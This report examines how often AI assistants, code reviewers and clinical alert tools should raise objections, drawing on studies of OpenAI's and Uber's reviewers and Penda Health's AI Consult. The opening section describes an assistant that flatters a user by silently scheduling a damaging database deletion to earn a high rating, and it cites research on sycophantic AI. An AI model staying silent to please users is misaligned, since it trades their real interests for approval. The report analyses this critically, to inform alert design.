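Suppose two employees each mistakenly ask for the 30-day deletion on a live database. The first employee's assistant objects. The employee is annoyed, looks up the policy, corrects the number and gives the conversation two stars out of five. The second employee's assistant schedules the job with a friendly confirmation and gets five stars that afternoon, before the records are deleted at midnight. A developer who trained the assistant on those ratings would teach it to stay silent, much as a gate trained on PRISM's acceptance target would learn to avoid stubborn users.

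Some experiments show this kind of conflict. Naveed and Fain cite work by Bo and colleagues in which agreeable assistants made it harder for people to correct their misconceptions in a technical task. They also describe a study by Cheng and colleagues of personal conflicts, in which a sycophantic AI made people more confident in their own position and less willing to repair the relationship. In the policy discussions, people's confidence in their opinion fell in 14% of conversations with the candid version and 4% of those with the ordinary one, although the evidence for an overall difference between versions was borderline. Losing some confidence can be good for people who had too much, but they may not feel well served.

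Ratings of trust are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. In the study of hostile intentions, explanations raised people's trust in the aid from 5.0 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale but barely changed how often they agreed with it (86% without explanations, 88% with them). *Transparent systems, opaque results* found a correlation of 0.45 between trust and following advice, which leaves nearly 80% of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

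Still, a developer shouldn't ignore annoyance. If annoyance leads people to skip later warnings or switch the assistant off, the resulting losses belong in F. But a rating given before the consequences appear can't measure how much loss a correct objection prevented.

Task results avoid this problem if someone grades them without knowing which assistant the user had. Total time also works if it includes time spent on repairs. Researchers could also ask people weeks later whether they regret ignoring an objection or wish the assistant had spoken up, although this would miss mistakes that people never discovered. The most direct method is to withhold some objections at random and compare the results. This is acceptable when the objections are about column headings, but for objections about changes to live databases, researchers would need a simulation.

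### The time it takes to check

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) measured total time, including repairs. In the study, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game. In one condition, they checked its work only at the end. In the other, the agent also stopped at checkpoints chosen to minimise the expected total time. At each checkpoint, people compared the latest screenshot with the agent's list of actions. If they found an error, they looked back for the first wrong step, and the agent redid everything from there.

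Checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229. They cut it by about 29% when the error came early and by only 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. Across both conditions, people spent an average of 32 seconds per task on confirmation, so a single confirmation took roughly half a minute at most.

The main comparison included only tasks with an error and left out the one error-free task that each person did. With a more accurate agent, checkpoints would often waste time. If they added 10 seconds to a task without an error, the harm would be 10 seconds and the benefit 36. Horvitz's formula then gives a threshold of 10/46, so checkpoints would be worthwhile only if the agent made an error in more than about 22% of tasks.

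In this study, what users preferred mostly matched what helped them. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the checkpoints, and 77% disagreed that the interruptions disrupted their work. They had experienced both conditions and could see how much rework a late discovery caused. Users' approval is probably a better guide to benefit when they have seen the consequences of both choices.

Even then, people's stated preferences can be misleading. Participants wanted more checks on important tasks, such as planning a trip, which fits a threshold based on stakes. But they also wanted fewer checks on tasks that seemed easy. Many considered the shopping task trivial, although agents often failed at it, and were frustrated by the errors. If an assistant asked users how often to interrupt, their answers would partly reflect how difficult they thought the task was.

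### Experience and tolerance for interruption

Xu, Yang and colleagues (May 2026), in *Pro²Assist*, tested a step-by-step assistant that watches through smart glasses and displays instructions for jobs such as making tea. Of the 20 participants, 18 found it useful. Four, most of whom had done the task before, considered the timing and content appropriate but found the messages somewhat lengthy or excessive and wanted them shorter. One experienced participant also complained about having to wait for the instruction on a short, simple step.

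Three participants noticed needless interruptions, such as when the assistant told someone still scooping peanut butter to move on. They found these acceptable because most were reminders that came a little early. Few people would be as forgiving if an assistant wrongly told them their plan was mistaken. A check that suppressed repeated guidance reduced perceived intrusiveness by more than half.

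Only eight participants had done the task before, so the study can suggest a difference between experts and beginners but can't measure it. It also tested instructions rather than objections. Experts don't benefit from being told a step they already know, but hearing that a document contradicts their plan can still help them a great deal. For experts, the better lesson is to keep objections short, which reduces the work of checking them without raising the risk of a missed error.

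### Putting measured values into the formula

The earlier example assumed that 50% of users heed a correct objection, that 40% would catch the mistake themselves and that checking takes a minute. The table replaces these assumptions one at a time with values from the experiments. It leaves out the effect on later warnings.

| Value changed | Source | Test copy | Live database |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Earlier example | 71% | 0.6% |
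| Checking takes half a minute | Zhou and colleagues | 64% | 0.5% |
| 75% heed the objection | *Transparent systems, opaque results* | 59% | 0.4% |
| 29% catch the mistake themselves | *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* | 66% | 0.5% |
| 95% catch the mistake themselves | Dixon and colleagues | Never object | 6.3% |

People rejected 29% of the aid's wrong recommendations, and the students caught 95% of the missed failures. In every row, the assistant should object about the live database at 20% confidence and stay silent about the test copy. A 2% suspicion about the live database justifies an objection in the first four rows but not in the last.

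The share of mistakes that users would catch themselves therefore matters most, but it is also the hardest to apply to a chat assistant, because both figures come from people checking a machine. In an earlier part of Zhou and colleagues' research, eight people reviewed real agents' work and failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Those errors were also the agents' rather than the reviewers' own. People who misremember a retention period have no reason to doubt it, and rereading the request will not help them, so the share of such mistakes they catch could be close to zero.

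The heeding rate has a similar weakness, because the participants in these experiments had no plan of their own to defend when the aid gave its advice. A user who has just announced a decision may resist a correct objection more strongly, or may welcome it because the consequences are real. These studies also don't show how long a user takes to resume work after a needless objection from a chat assistant, or how many such objections it takes before the user stops reading them, so the four minutes assumed for F and the one-point loss of attention remain guesses.

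A developer could estimate what share of mistakes people catch themselves by counting the errors in the edit histories of documents and scheduled jobs that authors corrected unprompted before any harm occurred. The developer would also have to search a sample of the unchanged work for mistakes that nobody found.

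## Code reviewers and clinical alerts in daily use

Some organisations already use AI systems built solely to object to professionals' work. Software companies use them to review code, and a chain of clinics in Kenya uses one to check diagnoses and prescriptions. The developers chose the thresholds for objecting deliberately and adjusted them after seeing how people reacted. These systems provide evidence from work with real mistakes and deadlines, which simulated users can't provide.

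### Why OpenAI's code reviewer leaves some bugs out

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it takes effect. OpenAI's AI reviewer comments on these requests. It checks every pull request in the company's own repositories, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 external ones a day. Trębacz and colleagues accepted slightly lower recall in return for higher precision, reasoning that programmers bypass a slow or noisy tool, so the problems it finds don't get fixed.

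Suppose a team's changes contain 100 serious bugs. A sensitive reviewer comments on 90 of them, but it raises so many false alarms that programmers read only 40% of its comments and fix 36 bugs. A stricter reviewer comments on 60, and programmers read 80% of its comments and fix 48. The sensitive reviewer would do better only if programmers read more than 53% of its comments. Trębacz and colleagues don't report how many fewer comments programmers read as false alarms increase, and they call the balance they chose "an opinionated guess".

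Better information can improve precision and recall together. Most earlier AI reviewers were given only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI gave it the whole repository and let it run the code. Training it specifically for code review helped further.

Even with little thinking time, the reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed. More thinking time mainly reduced false alarms. The test included only known bugs, so it can't show whether the new problems a reviewer reports after thinking for longer are real.

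### How teams adjust the balance

A team can instruct the reviewer to report only the most critical and certain problems, everything it finds, or something in between. On GitHub, a site for hosting code, the reviewer by default reports only problems rated P0 or P1, the two highest priorities. According to OpenAI's documentation, this keeps comments focused on high-priority risks.

Teams change the default by writing guidelines in a file called AGENTS.md. The reviewer follows the file closest to each piece of changed code, so a payments folder can have stricter rules than a folder of experiments. One of OpenAI's examples is "Treat typos in docs as P1." A rule like this changes the stakes the reviewer assumes but not its confidence, because the team is saying that typos matter more to it than to most teams. The company in the deletion example could write a similar rule for any change to a data-retention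 period. According to AgentPedia (2026), a July 2026 update lets the reviewer point the author to the team rule behind a comment. That should reduce the time authors spend checking comments, since looking up a rule is quicker than working out the reviewer's reasoning.

A code reviewer told to report only problems that are both critical and certain would say nothing about a 20% chance that a change destroys customer data, even though that is one of the warnings most worth giving. Words such as "critical" also don't show what threshold the reviewer will apply, and small changes in wording had large effects in Moon's experiments. A team that edits its guidelines should therefore run the reviewer on old changes with known bugs before relying on the new version.

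### A more sensitive setting for training

OpenAI also uses automated checks when it trains models to write code. These checks score the model's attempts, and OpenAI sets them to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues give two reasons for setting them differently from the reviewer that programmers see. The checks have extra information about the task, so there is no need to guess what the programmer intended, and they don't depend on anybody's trust.

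The formula leads to the same choice. For a bug that would waste ten minutes, the threshold is 36% with the earlier figures for checking and false alarms. In training, where no person reads the alarm, the threshold falls to about 1% if checking takes the equivalent of 0.01 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 0.1.

False alarms in training still do some harm, because a model that learns to satisfy an over-sensitive check may start writing overly cautious or stylised code, which frustrates the people who review it. OpenAI therefore trains the code reviewer meant for human use as a separate task.

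### What the acceptance figures leave open

Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, often with Codex's help, and more than 80% of reactions to the comments were positive. These are good results for a tool that interrupts people, but neither figure measures precision.

As with PRISM's offers, people can dismiss a correct comment or accept a wrong one. If programmers act on 75% of correct comments and no wrong ones, a rate of 52.7% means 70% of the comments are correct. If they behave like the students in Dixon and colleagues' gauge experiment, who acted on 93% of true alarms and 35% of false ones, the same rate means only 31% are correct. The positive reactions are even harder to interpret because they come only from people who chose to react.

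The rate also depends on who wrote the code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes some pull requests entirely by itself, and the reviewer comments on 36% of those. Authors made a change after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% for code written by people. The comments on Codex's work may be less accurate, or people may be slower to change code they didn't write because they know less about it.

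Checking a comment can take far longer than the one minute in the earlier examples. In a talk about the system, Trębacz described spending an hour on a comment that had looked wrong and finding that the reviewer was right. At 90% confidence, a comment that takes an hour to check is worthwhile only if the bug would waste more than 67 minutes. A busier programmer would have dismissed the comment after a glance, and a correct objection would have been recorded in the statistics as an unwanted one. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade comments had a similar problem, because it is hard to judge a comment on code that someone else wrote and maintains.

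Neither figure includes bugs the reviewer didn't mention. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged changes now need a later bug fix, which is closer to the result that matters. But they give no numbers or comparison group, and the models that write the code were improving at the same time. They also warn that teams may treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety. That would be especially wrong with this reviewer, because its developers chose to let some bugs go unreported.

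### Uber's separate thresholds

Uber built its own code reviewer, uReview, which analyses more than 90% of the changes its engineers submit. *uReview* (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025) describes two kinds of false positive. The model may report a problem that doesn't exist, or a real one that doesn't matter in that place, such as slow code in a part of the program where speed is unimportant.

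uReview divides the work between three assistants, which look for bugs, breaches of Uber's coding conventions and security flaws. A second model then gives each comment a confidence score, and the system discards comments that score too low. The cut-off depends on the assistant, the programming language and the category of comment. Uber sets these cut-offs using engineers' feedback and tests on changes with known problems. Another filter merges comments that overlap, and a last one removes whole categories that engineers have rarely found useful. Engineers disliked remarks about style, readability and minor logging changes, and valued those about incorrect behaviour and missing error handling.

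Separate cut-offs for each category of comment avoid the main weakness of one fixed level, but engineers' ratings reflect the annoyance of a needless comment better than the harm of a missed error. Suppose only 5% of the comments in a category are correct, each comment takes one minute to check, and each false alarm takes another four minutes. The category is still worth keeping if a correct comment saves more than 96 minutes, but engineers would probably rate it very poorly, and a filter based on ratings would remove it. A developer should therefore look at the worst bug a category has caught before switching it off.

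Engineers who rate uReview's comments mark 75% of them as useful, and Uber estimates that authors address about 65%. To get the second figure, Uber runs uReview five more times on the final version of the code. If none of those runs raises a similar comment, Uber counts the original as addressed. One run wouldn't be enough because the model doesn't report the same problems every time. An unfixed problem that the model reports in half of its runs has a 3% chance of being missed by all five, but one that it reports in 20% of its runs has a 33% chance. An invented problem may be especially unlikely to reappear, so some false alarms could count as addressed even though the author changed nothing.

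Uber compares its 65% with an internal audit in which authors accepted and addressed 51% of human reviewers' comments. This doesn't show that uReview is the better reviewer, because the audit counted a human comment only if the author considered it a bug and addressed it, whereas a uReview comment counted if it stopped reappearing. Human reviewers also comment on system design, which uReview is poorly placed to judge because it sees the code but not the database structure, the documentation or earlier changes.

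The estimated saving of 1,500 hours a week needs similar care. It assumes that without uReview a second person would spend ten minutes checking each change for the same problems, and Uber might never have asked anyone to do that.

### AI Consult's three levels

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma who often has no senior colleague to consult. In February 2024, Penda introduced AI Consult, a tool that gave feedback on a visit when the clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored advice that was correct.

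In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The tool's guidance on managing the illness matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. The reviewers found harmful advice in 115 cases, and in 67 of them it ended up in the final notes. In 118 cases, the tool helped clinicians remove a risk from their original notes.

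Estimates of how often such a tool is wrong depend heavily on who reviews its advice. Penda's own audit of 100 early cases had found no unsafe advice. If the true rate of harmful advice was 7.8%, as in the larger review, a random sample of 100 cases would contain none only about three times in 10,000. The two sets of reviewers probably used different standards, or their cases differed in some important way.

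Penda redesigned the tool in January 2025. It now runs in the background using OpenAI's GPT-4o and checks the record each time the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes its three levels.

| Level | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
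| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which they can open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up, which they must acknowledge before continuing |

This is close to Horvitz's arrangement with two thresholds. Penda reserves red for cases where harm is very likely or would be severe. In the instructions to the model, ordering a stool test for a patient with severe chest pain is red. A plausible but unconfirmed diagnosis of appendicitis is yellow, because the clinician has already recognised the danger and only needs to confirm it or refer the patient.

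A yellow alert can still be important. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert flagged his high heart rate, and the clinician, Vyonne Njeri, listened to his heart and heard a sign of a congenital defect, which a specialist confirmed. Fever commonly raises a baby's heart rate, so most alerts like this probably won't lead to a diagnosis, but listening to the heart takes about a minute and a missed defect can be very serious.

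Penda sets the levels through written explanations and examples instead of numerical cut-offs. In early tests, missing details in the patient's history triggered red alerts too often. Korom and colleagues say the requests for these details were not unreasonable, but meeting all of them would have required too large a change in how clinicians took notes. Penda relaxed the threshold for the history and kept missing vital signs at red, because a clinician needs those to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. So the main problem with the history alerts was the work they created. An accurate objection may not be worth raising if acting on it takes too long.

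Other needless alerts came up because the tool didn't match how the clinics worked. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) mentions alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take. A software fault also made the tool check unfinished notes whenever a clinician acknowledged a red alert, which could set off another one.

Before Penda added the green tick, clinicians who saw no alert waited in case one was on its way. In an early design, alerts also often came too late, because the tool checked the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back.

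### The 2025 study and the coaching behind it

Between January and April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The reported total is 39,849 visits, but the paper's two groups add up to 39,579, apparently because two digits were swapped. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

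| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the main period |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Investigations | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The first-month reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. In the main period, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14.

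In the first month, clinicians often didn't act on red alerts. Penda tracked this with a measure it called "left in red", the share of visits in which the tool's last check of some part of the record was still red. The tool also ran silently for the comparison group, so Penda could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. At the start, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red, so showing clinicians the alerts had made almost no difference.

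From March, Penda coached clinicians individually, presented cases where an alert had helped, and told each clinician how their left-in-red rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% in the comparison group. It fell to zero for the most responsive tenth of clinicians, but rose towards the end for those who had ignored the most alerts. The coaching probably caused much of the drop, but by then Penda had also made the tool faster and more reliable, and clinicians had had a month to get used to it.

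Clinicians with the tool also started to trigger fewer alerts. The share of their visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35%, while the comparison group's share stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid a pop-up, but the physicians' ratings suggest that at least some of the improvement was real.

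A low left-in-red rate is desirable only if the alerts are right. A clinician can also clear a red alert by changing a correct prescription. One clinician complained that the tool marked injections red even after the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down. Ranking clinicians by how many alerts they leave unresolved pressures them to comply even when they think an alert is wrong.

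The physicians' ratings give some idea of how informative the colours were.

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The colours were clearly related to the error rate for diagnosis and treatment, but showed no relation to it for investigations. Raters found an error in a third of the treatments that the tool had passed with a green tick. Few studies of alerts examine the cases without a warning. The exact percentages are uncertain because two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether it contained an error.

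Because of the extra checking, the typical visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At 3.4 extra minutes per visit, preventing one treatment error took roughly 48 minutes of clinicians' time, though the same minutes also prevented other kinds of error. That time is well spent if the error would have harmed the patient, but not if it was only giving an unnecessary cough syrup.

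Two patients died after the tool raised urgent red alerts that their clinicians didn't see or may not have seen. One was a young adult with chest pain in the comparison group, where the tool ran silently and raised several red alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen levels in the other group. Those alerts came early in the first month, when the pop-ups did not appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Penda's reviewers thought that acting on the alerts might have prevented both deaths.

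OpenAI paid for the study of its own model, took part in the analysis and selected the physician raters, and several authors worked there. An independent trial was therefore important.

### The 2026 randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in designing or analysing it. Between April and July 2025, 9,691 patients saw one of 103 clinical officers, about half of whom had AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

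Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinician didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reverses the direction of the difference because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group. The confidence interval includes an odds ratio of 1, which means no effect, so the trial doesn't show that the tool prevented treatment failures. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

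The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which is a large effect to expect from an alert. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Another co-author, Alastair Denniston, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many illnesses in primary care clear up by themselves. For setting the threshold, this means that the stakes of an uncorrected mistake in primary care are low on average, although a few mistakes are disastrous.

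A panel of Kenyan family doctors rated the notes from 2,000 of the visits, again without knowing who had the tool. The odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan when the clinician had AI Consult. Some of this improvement may be in the notes rather than the care, because clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into them. The trial found no significant difference in several direct measures of care. Among patients with a fever, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with the tool and 46% without it, though these figures come from only 315 patients.

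The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases (definitely so in 49.4% and mostly so in 42.4%) and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Safe and appropriate advice isn't necessarily worth an interruption. Njeri told NPR that the recommendations were helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. An alert telling a clinician to record something they have already checked, for example, would be safe and appropriate but unhelpful.

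Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The heeding rate is 20% if only full agreement counts, and 77% if partial agreement counts too. If users of a software assistant behaved the same way, the threshold for the live database would be 1.4% at the lower rate and 0.4% at the higher one. These thresholds assume, as before, that 40% of users would catch the mistake themselves, and they leave out later warnings. A developer measuring heeding should check whether the user fixed the part that mattered.

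The panel judged clinicians' decisions about following the advice to be justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716. Clinicians rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so they must have followed some or all of it in at least 484 of the cases the panel called unjustified. The panel may have thought that following only part of the advice was a mistake. The total of 716 is a poor measure of missed errors because it counts skipping a minor suggestion the same as missing a vital step.

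Unlike in the 2025 study, clinicians in the trial were given no extra incentives to use the tool. The typical consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. This may mean that the extra time seen in the earlier study is avoidable, or that clinicians spent less effort on the alerts.

### A trial that changed the threshold

Both Penda studies compared clinicians who had AI Consult with clinicians who didn't, so they can show whether one set of thresholds is better than no alerts, but not whether a higher or lower threshold would be better still. Uber and OpenAI adjusted their thresholds repeatedly, and Uber tested some changes on randomly chosen users, but neither company has published a comparison of bug rates at different thresholds.

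The best evidence on this comes from older hospital software that warns doctors when two drugs may interact. Doctors have long suffered from alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many that weren't worth reading. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) cites studies in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. The review *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that clinicians in intensive care overrode about 90%, and that 84% of those overrides seemed appropriate.

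A high override rate can therefore mean that doctors are using good judgement. Doctors override 90 of every 100 such alerts, about 76 of them reasonably and 14 unreasonably. Even if all ten alerts they accept are correct, they act on only ten of 24 correct alerts. The harm comes from overriding the other 14, which doctors might have noticed if they hadn't had to dismiss the 76.

Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues tested a stricter alert threshold in nine Dutch intensive care units (*The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, 2024). Doctors and pharmacists first decided which drug combinations were dangerous enough in intensive care to need avoiding or special monitoring. The units then switched, one after another in random order, to software that warned only about these high-risk combinations. Among 9,887 patients, the rate at which staff gave high-risk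 combinations fell by 12% after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%).

This supports the idea that people respond better to fewer and more serious warnings, but the trial changed more than the threshold. Five of the nine units already had interaction alerts and lost the less useful ones, while the other four received alerts for the first time. All nine also received training and reports comparing their prescribing with that of other units. The 12% combines all of these effects. The main outcome also counted only the combinations that the new software still warned about, so it couldn't show any harm from switching off the other warnings.

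Penda could run a cleaner test with the system it already has. AI Consult could show a random half of its borderline alerts as a red pop-up and the rest as a yellow bell, while the most serious alerts stay red. The alert text and the coaching would be the same for everyone. Physicians who didn't know which version the clinician had seen would then rate the care in these visits and in a sample of visits with no alert. The test would show whether forcing clinicians to read borderline alerts prevents enough errors to justify the extra interruptions.
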